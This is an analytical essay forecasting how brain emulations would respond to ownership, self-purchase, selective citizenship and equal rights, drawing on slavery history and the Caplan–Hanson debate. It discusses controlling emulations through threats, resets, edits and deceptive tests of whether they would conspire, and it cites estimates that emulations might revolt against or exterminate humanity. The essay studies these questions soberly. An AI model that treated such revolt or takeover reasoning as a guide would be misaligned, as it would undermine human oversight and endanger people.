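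The route may have been more accessible before sugar plantations took over western Cuba. In 1792 free people of colour made up about a fifth of the island's population, although many had been born free.

People still worked hard to buy their freedom. Desideria Granados saved 612 pesos "through privations". In a few months as a drover and stevedore, Blas Cagigal made a third of what he had made in 28 years on a sugar plantation. This fits Lois and Petkanopoulou's finding that players kept trying to rise as long as they could not tell whether it was possible.

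But coartación did not rule out rebellion. It was still in force when Cuba's first war of independence began in 1868, and the rebels soon declared a qualified emancipation, which gave slaves another possible way to freedom. Veeser also reports that Spain came to use coartación to postpone abolition, which did not come until 1886. A government could similarly cite self-purchase as a reason not to end the ownership of emulations.

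#### Where the comparison fails

Owners of emulations might have less reason than Roman owners to offer freedom. In Dari-Mattiacci's model, an owner who can easily see whether a slave is working will prefer threats, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. Threats become expensive when the owner often makes mistakes, because the punishment has to be more severe to have the same effect and often falls on slaves who did work, which damages the owner's investment.

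The punishment needed to make a slave work rises quickly as the owner gets worse at telling whether the slave worked. Suppose that the effort of working is as bad for the slave as a punishment of size *e*, and that the owner has probability *q* of misjudging whether the slave worked. To make working the better choice, the punishment must be at least *e*/(1 − 2*q*). If the owner is wrong 5% of the time, the punishment is about 1.1*e*, and a slave who works suffers it one time in twenty. If the owner is wrong 40% of the time, the punishment is 5*e*, and a slave who works suffers it two times in five. The average punishment for a slave who works is 36 times as great in the second case as in the first.

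An owner who could inspect everything an emulation did would make few such mistakes, and could repair the damage from any punishment by restoring a saved copy. This would weaken both reasons for offering rewards in the model. Dari-Mattiacci credits the economist Stefano Fenoaltea with a third reason, which is that pain makes people anxious and therefore careless, so punishment suits rowing better than bookkeeping. This should still hold for emulations if they keep human psychology. Owners might therefore allow self-purchase voluntarily in work that requires care, but elsewhere only if the law required it.

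A freed Roman slave could also blend in, because Roman slaves had no single colour or origin, and children born to them after they were freed were full citizens. A freed emulation is still an emulation, and so is any copy it makes. Cuba is the better comparison here, because freed people there still belonged to a group that others looked down on.

### Debt

The forecast for debt is an average of two groups. Emulations that expect to clear the debt should behave much like those saving for freedom, with a mix of perhaps 60 / 10 / 10 / 20. For those whose wages barely exceed their running costs and who see no way out, a reasonable guess is 10 / 20 / 30 / 40. If the groups are equal in size, the average is the 35 / 15 / 20 / 30 in the table. These figures are all inferences, and the average would change if hardware prices rose enough to push many emulations from one group into the other.

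Much of the challenge might not be aimed at humans as a group. Indebted emulations could demand lower interest from a creditor that was itself a rich clan of emulations, and humans might take the debtors' side. A forecaster should count this as a challenge to the ranking of humans above emulations only if the debtors blame the fact that humans wrote the terms.

A law that cancelled any debt remaining after, say, thirty subjective years would most help the emulations with the least income left after expenses. Alternatively, creditors could take a percentage of income for a limited time instead of fixed payments, an arrangement that *The Future of Slavery* describes as closely related to debt. An emulation whose wage fell would then owe less that year instead of falling further behind. Either change should move some emulations from the second mix towards the first.

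### Selective admission

The forecast for selective admission assumes that a few emulations become citizens each year and the rest remain owned. In the tokenism experiment, people with even a 2% chance of entering the higher group were less interested in collective protest than people with no chance. This suggests that selective admission would lead many emulations to work on their own applications. Most would do nothing because they would expect to fail.

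Admitting a few emulations would probably not change how humans saw the rest. According to Tajfel, both groups tend to treat people who rise from a despised group as surprising exceptions, and the higher group still regards them as specimens of the group they came from. A human who admired an emulation judge could therefore still think poorly of emulations in general.

People who are admitted but treated this way can turn against the system. French colonial governments used strict criteria to decide which of their subjects counted as more or less French. Tajfel says that this policy fostered revolt among some of those who passed. His examples are Frantz Fanon, Aimé Césaire and Léopold Senghor. Césaire and Senghor developed *négritude*, a positive idea of Black identity, and Senghor became president of Senegal. Emulations who became citizens but found that humans still would not treat them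 as equals could likewise lead a movement, and they would be much harder to silence than owned emulations.

An emulation that became a citizen on a forged record might instead be among the strictest defenders of the entry standards. Tajfel reports an experiment by Glynis Breakwell in which schoolgirls could cheat to get into a higher-status group. The girls who cheated favoured that group more strongly than those who had earned their place.

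### Free workers without a vote

A free worker can become rich but cannot vote, so a forecaster has to apply the rule separately to work and to politics. At work, the boundary looks open, so the rule predicts individual mobility. In politics, the boundary is closed to every emulation, but court cases and elections make the law look changeable. The rule therefore predicts social competition there, provided that emulations also think their exclusion is unfair. The same emulation might spend most of its time on its career and give a tenth of its income to a campaign for the vote.

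Free workers' chance to rise through their jobs may do little to weaken their campaign. In Lois and Petkanopoulou's experiments, good prospects of rising had no detectable effect on collective action, while the belief that joint action could succeed mattered a lot. Free workers also have money and access to courts, and nobody can delete them for joining a party. This suggests that roughly equal numbers would mainly challenge humans and mainly pursue their own careers, and that nearly all the challengers would act lawfully.

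Some emulations will think it fair to deny them the vote because copying could let them outnumber other voters. If a government limited copying and still refused them the vote, they would lose that reason to accept their exclusion. The forecast for challenge should then rise, perhaps to 45% or 50%, even though the limit itself would be their only new material grievance.

The arrangement also assumes that emulations can change jobs in practice. Hanson argues that the harder it is to change jobs, the more an ordinary job resembles slavery under mixed control. If one company owned most of the hardware, an emulation that quit might find no other hardware to run on. Individual mobility would then look much less possible, even though the law allows it.

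### Equal citizenship

Once emulations have equal rights, they have no legal boundary left to cross or attack. Tajfel mentions Scots living in England, and Catholics in Britain and the United States, as groups whose members could keep or give up their differences as they wished. When nobody obstructs them, membership of such a group gradually matters less. Emulations might then identify more with a profession or a country than with each other.

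According to Tajfel, some early leaders of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People hoped that enough individual integration would make the label "black" more or less irrelevant. Integration advanced greatly after the Second World War, but discrimination persisted, and the militant movements of the 1960s asserted a separate Black identity. Tajfel argues that, in general, a group becomes more united when it wants to merge with others and they resist. This suggests that equal rights would increase group feeling among emulations if humans kept avoiding them as neighbours or refusing to work under them.

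Low wages are the other source of trouble. If emulations blamed them on the price of hardware, the gap between emulations and humans would work like a class difference. Emulations would try to acquire hardware, or vote for a party that promised to tax its owners, some of whom would be emulations themselves. If they thought employers paid them badly because they were copies, the division between emulations and humans would remain. The forecast of 20% for challenge assumes that most would blame the price of hardware. If most thought they were badly paid because they were copies, 35% would be a better guess.

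If copying let emulations outnumber human voters, humans rather than emulations would feel insecure, and might demand that all copies of one person share a single vote. Under that rule, each copy's share would be tiny, so the prediction for free workers without a vote would apply instead.

### A reform that opens a route and then closes it

A government might adopt several of these arrangements in turn. Suppose emulations run at about human speed, one in five has bought its freedom by the end of the second stage, and nobody else does so before the last stage. All the figures are rough inferences, like those in the table.

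1. *Ownership.* With no alternative in sight, about 5% mainly challenge humans.
2. *Self-purchase.* Most emulations start saving, and about 10% challenge humans. But each emulation that buys its freedom becomes a free worker without a vote, and about 35% of free workers challenge humans. Once a fifth are free, the overall share is 0.2 × 35% + 0.8 × 10% = 15%.
3. *Selective admission.* The government starts to grant citizenship to a few freed emulations each year. Some who would have joined the campaign prepare applications instead. If the share of free emulations who challenge humans falls to 20%, the overall share falls to 12%.
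4. *Admission closed.* The government stops granting citizenship. Perhaps 50% of free emulations now challenge humans, and 15% of owned ones, since freedom no longer leads to anything further. The overall share rises to 22%.
5. *Equal citizenship.* The government frees everyone and grants the vote. The table's forecast is 20%, but 30% seems more likely at first, because the campaign already has members and funds and has learned that pressure works. It would probably turn to wages, and act mostly through elections, lawsuits and lawful strikes.

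If the government had gone directly from the third stage to the fifth, it would have avoided the rise in the fourth and perhaps some of the distrust in the fifth. Much faster emulations would experience even a short closure as a very long exclusion, and by the time they got the vote, the movement could be older, in subjective years, than any human government.

#### Why closing a route may be worse than never opening it

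Among free emulations, the forecast for challenge is 35% if nobody has ever offered citizenship, 20% while a few can get it, and 50% after the offer ends. It is highest after the offer ends partly because the most ambitious emulations then return to the group. They have money, they know the officials and the rules, and they have just lost something they worked for. The government has also shown that it can admit emulations, so excluding them no longer looks natural. The prisoners in the BBC study moved from seeking promotion to revolt in much the same way, although other things were changing at the time.

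Applicants may also be unable to go back to their old position. In 104 BC the Roman senate decreed that no citizen of an allied state should be a slave in a Roman province. Diodorus says that the governor of Sicily held hearings and freed more than 800 people within a few days, which left slaves all over the island "agog with hopes of freedom". After prominent locals objected, he stopped the hearings and told the applicants to return to their masters. Instead, they took refuge in a sanctuary and discussed revolution. The war that followed lasted about four years.

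The collection at Fordham University also includes a different version by Cassius Dio, in which the hearings concerned complaints about ill-treatment and the slaves formed a band because they feared the masters they had accused. If emulations had to apply for freedom or citizenship by name, their owners would know which ones wanted to leave. A government that closed the scheme could reduce the danger to applicants by deciding the applications it had already received.

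López Barja compares the Sicilian war with a revolt at Coro, Venezuela, in 1795. In 1789 the Spanish crown had issued instructions that favoured slaves, and a false rumour spread that the instructions freed them all. The suspension of the instructions was an important factor in the revolt. Emulations could therefore react to the loss of a route to freedom that never existed, if enough of them believed in it.

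For over 1,300 years, men in China could enter the governing elite through a civil service exam, with a quota of entry-level candidates for each area. The government abolished the exam in 1905. Bai and Jia (2016), in *Elite Recruitment and Political Stability*, compared 262 prefectures and found that those with higher quotas per person were more likely to take part in revolution afterwards. They also had more uprisings in 1911, during the revolution that ended imperial rule. Bai and Jia think the most likely explanation is that abolition hurt more people hoping to join the elite where quotas had been higher. Strong social ties made the effect larger.

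This study supports the claim that closing a wider route causes more trouble than closing a narrower one. It cannot show what would have happened if China had never held the exam. Revolution might have come centuries earlier. The candidates were also educated men hoping for office, so they resemble freed emulations seeking citizenship more than owned ones seeking freedom.

Never opening a route can also lead to revolt. An earlier slave war broke out in Sicily in the 130s BC with no cancelled hearings to provoke it. López Barja attributes the outbreak to a rich owner, Damophilus, who branded his slaves, tortured them and gave them no food. Ancient estimates of the number of rebels run from about 60,000 to 200,000, probably more than in the later war. A government that rules harshly and never opens a route may therefore face a worse revolt than one that opens a route and closes it. The prediction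 that closing a route is worse than never opening one applies only if other conditions are the same.

### Quiet arrangements and just ones

Ownership with no alternative in sight has the lowest forecast for challenge in the table, at 5%, compared with 20% for equal citizenship. A government that wanted only to avoid conflict might therefore choose to own emulations and keep them from learning of any better arrangement.

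People can be quiet because they think they are well treated, because they are afraid, or because they cannot imagine anything else. Tajfel writes that a person can be happy in a ghetto as long as its community remains intact, and gives the Jewish small towns of Tsarist Russia as an example. He still counts this as a way of accepting an inferior position. The real contentment of people in those towns did not make the laws that confined Jews any fairer.

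Those in charge can also produce acceptance deliberately. At the Roman festival of the Compitalia, people hung up a woollen doll for each free member of the household and a plain woollen ball for each slave. López Barja interprets this as one of the rituals that taught slaves to see themselves as less than human. Owners of emulations could use similar rituals, or copy minds that had never objected to anything. A survey would then find little discontent, but that would be poor evidence that the emulations had agreed to their position.

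The forecast is still relevant to the choice, because conflict would hurt emulations as well as humans. If two arrangements treat emulations equally well, the one with less expected conflict is better. But someone who thinks it wrong to own a mind could reasonably prefer an arrangement with a 20% forecast of conflict to one that allows ownership and has a 5% forecast. A government choosing between them would have to decide what it owes emulations, which a prediction of their behavior cannot determine.

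## Checking whether findings about people carry over to emulations

An emulation of somebody who hates being looked down on should hate it too. A faithful emulation would keep its original's wish for esteem and habit of comparing groups, and the predictions of social identity theory depend on little more than that. A forecast of what emulations will do doesn't depend on whether they are conscious. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* raises the possibility that different hardware would give uploaded minds different emotions. But a model whose emotions differed much from its original's would be a poor emulation, and people who had known the original would probably notice.

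The findings should therefore carry over about as well as they do from one group of people to another, which is only moderately well. They could carry over less well if owners copy unusual people or edit the copies, if very long or fast lives change emulations in unintended ways, or if emulations care more about some smaller group than about emulations in general.

### Caplan and Hanson on whom owners would copy

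Caplan and Hanson argued about the first of these problems from June to October 2016, starting with Caplan's review of Hanson's *The Age of Em* on the economics website Econlib. Hanson reasons about emulations by analogy with people, but he expects only a tiny, carefully chosen group to supply the scans. Caplan asked why employers would not choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. He also asked why owners would not use pain to motivate emulations. He argued that employers today avoid it because their workers would quit, but Stalin's nuclear scientists did not have that option and worked hard for fear of execution.

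Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that threats of pain seem useful only for routine physical work. He thinks the best guide to emulations is the few hundred most productive people alive, and pain doesn't motivate them. We can also understand workers who differed a good deal from us by analogy with ourselves, such as the men in the United States, France and Germany who worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850. Hanson expects that we can understand emulations somewhat more submissive than us in the same way.

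In *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin*, Caplan objected that research on motivation mostly covers people who are free to quit. He agreed that Soviet and Nazi forced labourers usually produced little, but said the camps existed mainly to crush enemies. In his view, slaveholders offered rewards partly because they could not tell how much each slave could do. An owner who threatened to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output would have to kill 90% of the workforce. An owner of copies would know much more about their ability and could set threats accordingly. Dari-Mattiacci's model of Roman slavery supports this, because threats in the model cost owners less when they make fewer mistakes.

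Hanson then challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book, and Caplan judged it 80% wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson counted 12 disagreements among 19 usable verdicts, or 63%. Half of the 12 came from Caplan's belief that emulations would be literally robot-like, forming groups and identifying with them only on command. If Caplan is right about that, social identity theory does not apply to emulations. Hanson asked him to name any highly productive workers who fit the description.

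#### Evidence from slavery

Caplan pointed to the economics of slavery, so Hanson reviewed it in *The Future of Slavery*. He found no data on whether slave buyers paid more for docile slaves. Personality researchers place docility under passivity, which tends to go with agreeableness, neuroticism and low openness. Of these, only agreeableness generally suggests higher productivity in modern jobs.

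The slave prices that Hanson reports from the American South support his view less clearly than he suggests. Buyers paid more for artisan skills, but also for a guarantee that a slave would not run away. They paid less for slaves whose owners had chosen to sell than for those whose owners had to. Buyers may have suspected that a willing seller was getting rid of somebody defiant, although they could equally have suspected a hidden illness.

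Hanson also argued that slaves had usually been a minority, at about 10% of the population in the American South. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, corrected this figure to between at least 25% in Tennessee and 57% in South Carolina. South Carolina shows that most people in a society can be slaves, but not whether their owners would choose them for docility.

#### Test copies and supervision

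In July, Caplan restated his case on Econlib. He predicted that "a large majority" of emulations would effectively be slaves with little human personality. Most people would not see them as human, and humans would decide which brains to copy. An employer could run a few dozen test copies with life-or-death incentives, record what they achieved, and threaten the other copies with pain if they achieved less.

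A reader, Peter McCluskey, replied that this works only if tasks stay much the same over long periods of the emulations' own time. If a human owner checks on them once a day, ordinary emulations experience three or four years between checks. McCluskey compares them to sailors on the longest voyages of a few centuries ago, which were not a typical setting for successful slavery. Emulated managers might run fast enough to do millennia of work between checks. An owner could slow all the emulations to human speed, but would then lose business to faster competitors.

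Hanson replied in *Caplan Debate Status* that the first scans would kill the people scanned, so those people would either volunteer because they expected decent treatment as emulations or have to be killed against their will. Caplan added in *Robin's Turing Test* that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners don't have to spend resources frightening them. He mentioned the "breakers" to whom slaveholders sent rebellious slaves, and expected people to have about as much sympathy for emulations as for video game characters.

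Some evidence bears on whether people would sympathize with emulations. In five experiments with 3,455 participants in total, *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* found that people attributed very little consciousness even to imaginary AI systems that looked and behaved exactly like humans. But according to PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds?*, which discusses Lucius Caviola's research, people refuse to "harm" AI in economic games even when they say it is not conscious. Caplan may therefore be right about what people will believe but wrong about how they will treat emulations. Neither finding concerns a copy of a real person, and refusing to harm an AI in a game is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a profitable workforce.

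### What selection would do to the forecast

Caplan's two methods of control would both keep emulations quiet, but for different reasons. A docile emulation does not much mind its position, so it should stay quiet even if the owner stops making threats. A frightened one may think its position outrageous and join a revolt as soon as the danger passes. A forecaster could tell which kind an owner has by watching what happens when punishment lapses for a while, for example because the owner goes bankrupt.

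The more people an employer can choose from, the more docile the chosen ones can be. Suppose an employer wants somebody in the top 1% for ability, docility is unrelated to ability, and 1,000 people have volunteered. Ten of them are able enough, and the most docile of those ten will typically be in about the top 10% for docility. With a million volunteers, 10,000 are able enough, and the most docile of them may be in the top 0.01%. Caplan's prediction therefore becomes more plausible as scanning becomes common. It also requires only a few such people, because copies of each could fill a whole industry. Hanson's point that the typical productive worker is not robot-like therefore does not refute it.

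The people who volunteer may not be docile. Laakasuo and Rodríguez Hannikainen (2021), in *The dark path to eternal life*, found that Machiavellian people, who tend to be cynical and manipulative, were more likely to approve of mind uploading. They see this as support for the worry that people with antisocial personalities might adopt the technology disproportionately. People who approve of uploading may not volunteer for it, however, and an employer could turn such volunteers away. If it accepted them, more emulations would probably try to improve their own position alone, and fewer would make sacrifices for the group.

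If owners select for docility, the emulations' beliefs will no longer predict their actions as they do in people. The emulations may still say that the ranking is unfair and could change, but fewer will act on this, so some of those forecast to choose social competition will fall under "none of these" instead. To detect such selection, an assessor could compare the people whose scans owners copy most with everyone who volunteered. If volunteers who had joined unions or argued with their managers were equally good workers but much less likely to be copied, owners would probably be selecting for docility.

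The forecast was that 40% of owned emulations with an alternative in sight would mainly challenge humans. Suppose strong selection would reduce this to 10%, and a forecaster puts the chance of strong selection at 30%. The average is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 40% = 31%. Reporting the 10% and the 40% separately is more useful, because on these assumptions the actual share is unlikely to be near 31%.

#### Choosing a willing servant and making one

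Another reader of Caplan's July post asked why owners would not just copy people who enjoy servitude. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, discuss a related case, where a developer shapes a mind until it is willing. They imagine a company that makes an emulation called Emma safe by deceiving her, erasing her memories, and causing her fear whenever she has an unwanted thought. They argue that making such a mind safe can easily involve treating it in ways that would be gravely wrong if done to a person.

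Bradley and Saad think that making Emma want to serve does not solve the problem. The company cannot build the wish in from the start, so it has to mistreat her before she can approve of the treatment, and any consent she then gives is a product of what it did to her. A copy of somebody who already enjoyed serving would avoid this objection, since its wishes came from its own life. But Bradley and Saad also think that a mind should have the chance to reflect on its values and change them, and an owner who depended on those values would have a reason to prevent this. The company in their story gives Emma an aversion to reflecting on hers.

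Emma would be a poor subject for the decision rule. She begins as an average of thousands of brain scans, so she has no single original whose history could help to predict her. Her own reports would also be less useful than tests of her behavior, because her makers trained her to say that she is happy to work for nothing. The company runs such tests by giving her copies false opportunities to conspire or overthrow humanity. These tests are the best way to find out whether emulations are dangerous, but they rely on deception, which Bradley and Saad think wrongs the emulations. If an emulation with normal human motives found out about the tests, it would also have a new grievance.

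### Editing and drift

Owners could also change an emulation after copying it. Hanson's *Alexander on Age of Em* quotes a review by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who expects employers to remove sexual desire, add stimulants and keep making changes until emulations want to think only about the task. He calls the result "lobotomized and drugged". Hanson replies that traits that look like distractions are often useful. Workers who take breaks get more done, a wandering mind can notice a hidden problem, and people who look after their relationships with colleagues often do better than those who focus only on the task.

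The wish for esteem is probably among the useful traits. It makes people want a promotion and mind a bad review. If an employer removed it, an emulation might stop resenting humans but also stop caring about doing good work. This is an inference, and it is weaker for simple jobs where quality is easy to check.

Experiments on copies could find edits that nobody would have predicted. Shulman describes altering the software to imitate drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes. Most alterations would probably leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make them more productive, and the experimenter could delete the other copies. Strong competition might force firms to adopt an edit that raised output even if it also increased the risk of insanity or changed the emulation's values. A firm could replace its whole workforce with copies of the edited version, so the motives of a million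 workers might change overnight.

The prediction assumes that emulations want esteem, so an edit that removed this wish would undermine it and make all three responses to low status rarer. An edit that made emulations unstable would make the prediction unreliable without biasing it in any particular direction. To check for either effect, an assessor could run an edited and an unedited copy of the same scan, give both the same insulting news about emulations, and compare what they do.

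Experience can change motives too, and Hanson argues in *Shulman On Superorgs* that detecting and removing the resulting differences between copies could be expensive. A forecast based on a new copy may therefore be wrong, in either direction, about a copy that has worked for centuries. If copies of one scan give more varied answers as they age, the assessor should forecast a wider range of responses for older copies.

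Owners can limit drift by resetting emulations, which would make unrest less likely. In Bradley and Saad's story, Emma's performance falls if she runs for more than about a hundred subjective years, so the company keeps returning her to earlier states. For many office tasks, she works best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a pleasant holiday. An emulation that starts every day like this cannot build up a grievance or get to know others who share it. Each reset copy would have to learn its position again, so the forecast depends mainly on how long each copy runs between resets.

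### Speed and the timing of unrest

In his first review, Caplan calculated that if each generation of emulations had only a 0.5% chance of seizing humans' property, the chance in one human year would be about 40%. That assumes about 100 generations in a year. At a thousand times human speed, with 25 subjective years to a generation, there would be 40, and the chance would be about 18%. According to Econlib (2016), Hanson gave a 30% chance at a public debate in October that emulations would exterminate humanity within a year of their creation, though he commented that he had meant *at most* 30%. Caplan was criticising Hanson's picture of emulations and does not expect this himself, because he thinks they would be docile.

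The calculation treats the risk as constant in the emulations' own time. That may be right for unrest that starts in their own discussions, since faster emulations have more of these in a calendar year. But many revolts follow something the authorities did, such as ending promotion in the BBC study. Human courts and legislatures make decisions at the same rate however fast emulations run, so a fast emulation would experience centuries with no such trigger. Faster emulations could therefore revolt more often per calendar year but less often per subjective year.

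Running members of the same clans at different speeds would help to show which effect is stronger. If one group runs at a hundred times human speed and another at a thousand, the faster group should have about ten times as many protests per calendar year if unrest comes from within the groups, and about the same number if human decisions set it off.

In the decision rule, speed mainly affects the judgement of stability, and the wait between human decisions could change that judgement in either direction. Emulations that wait centuries for a ruling may become contemptuous, or they may get used to their position and stop comparing themselves with humans. Asking them at the beginning, middle and end of the wait would show whether anger was growing or fading.

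Speed also changes whom emulations deal with. If humans are too slow to supervise them, owners will need emulated managers, and McCluskey expects these managers to sympathize with their workers much as human managers do. The workers might then complain mostly about their managers and seldom think about the human owners. In that case, the forecast would overestimate challenges to humans. A sign of this would be workers naming managers in their complaints but rarely mentioning owners or the law.

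### Loyalty to a clan or a team

The first step in the decision rule is to check whether emulations identify with emulations as a group. Hanson expects them to be more attached to smaller groups. In his chapter *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* (2014), he predicts that they would base their identity less on their individual personality and abilities and more on membership of a particular team. He expects clans to jointly advertise the abilities their members share, while each member tries to show that it is a loyal team player.

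An emulation could have conflicting loyalties to its clan and its team. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of Hanson's book, explains that clans would specialise, teams would combine members of several clans, and firms would copy the most successful teams whole. In *Cooperate or Specialize*, Hanson says that firms and cities would watch for clan nepotism and avoid depending too much on any one clan. He compares this with industrial societies, which had to weaken strong family clans so that people could change jobs and deal fairly with strangers. If employers succeed in limiting clan influence, copies from the same clan, who are best placed to organise a protest together, would have their strongest daily ties to teammates from other clans.

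Copied teams would also provide a new standard of comparison. Hanson's *Help Me Imagine* suggests that members of a copied group might want to know how the other copies were doing, including how many couples were still together. They might even arrange to live similar lives to make the results more relevant. A team might care much more about having fallen behind its double than about ranking below humans.

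The prediction would then fail at its first question, and it would overestimate challenges to humans and underestimate rivalry between emulations. The failure might be only partial, because the total link from identification to collective action in van Zomeren and colleagues' model is 0.34. If emulations identified with their class one standard deviation less than people in the studies did with their groups, we would expect their collective action to be only about a third of a standard deviation lower. Anger or a strong belief that action would succeed could make up for that.

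A version of the minimal group experiments would measure these loyalties. An emulation could divide 100 points among a teammate from another clan, a copy of itself in another team, an unconnected emulation and an unconnected human. If it gave them 45, 35, 10 and 10, it would be loyal to its team and its clan but would show no preference for emulations over humans. A division of 40, 30, 25 and 5 would show a clear preference for emulations. The decision rule depends on the difference between the last two shares.

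### Tests before the first human emulation

Researchers could study some of these questions now. They could start with Lois and Petkanopoulou's income game, in which four players divide points between a personal account, a public pool and cash, and add rules that imitate the life of an emulation:

- *Copying.* One participant's choice fills three of the four seats, and the participant receives the earnings of one of those seats at random.
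- *Replacement.* A player who puts more than half their points into the pool may lose the seat to a recording of their own choices from a practice round, played before anyone knew about the income gap. The player earns nothing while the recording plays.
- *Delay.* The high-income group answers complaints after every two rounds in some sessions and after every twenty in others.

The copying rule needs a control for the number of points each participant has. Suppose the pool must reach 24 points. Four separate players with ten points each have to contribute an average of six, but a participant who fills three seats has 30 points and can reach the threshold alone. If such participants contributed more, it might be because they controlled more points. The experimenters should therefore give other participants a single seat with 30 points. Only a difference between these two groups would suggest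 that people treat a seat that copies them as more than extra points.

Replacement could likewise reduce joint action in two ways. Players may fear losing their seats, or the recordings may contribute fewer points and make success less likely. Lowering the threshold by the expected shortfall in the recordings' contributions would remove most of the second effect. If players still contributed less, fear of replacement would be the likely cause.

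Researchers could help settle the dispute between Caplan and Hanson by studying skilled workers who cannot easily quit, such as those whose visas tie them to one employer. Caplan's position would look stronger if harsh treatment raised the quality of their work over several years, and Hanson's would if it lowered quality even though they stayed. People who sign up to have their brains preserved after death may resemble the first volunteers for scanning more closely than students do, so researchers could also give them personality tests.

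Mice form dominance hierarchies, so researchers could check whether an emulated mouse that had lost its contests behaved towards the winners as its original did. A match would be evidence, which no human experiment can provide, that motives connected with rank can survive emulation. It would not show that identification with a large group survives, because mice have nothing much like it. Language models are already easy to copy and can discuss group identity fluently, but their answers in an experiment would not show what an emulation with human motives would do.

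None of these tests could show how a person responds to having a real copy. A participant who fills three seats is still one person, and one who loses a seat to a recording loses only money. The game lasts about an hour, so it could reveal impatience with a slow authority but not the effect of waiting for centuries. It also cannot show which people owners would choose to copy. The first good evidence on that would be the contracts scanning companies offer and the list of people they accept.
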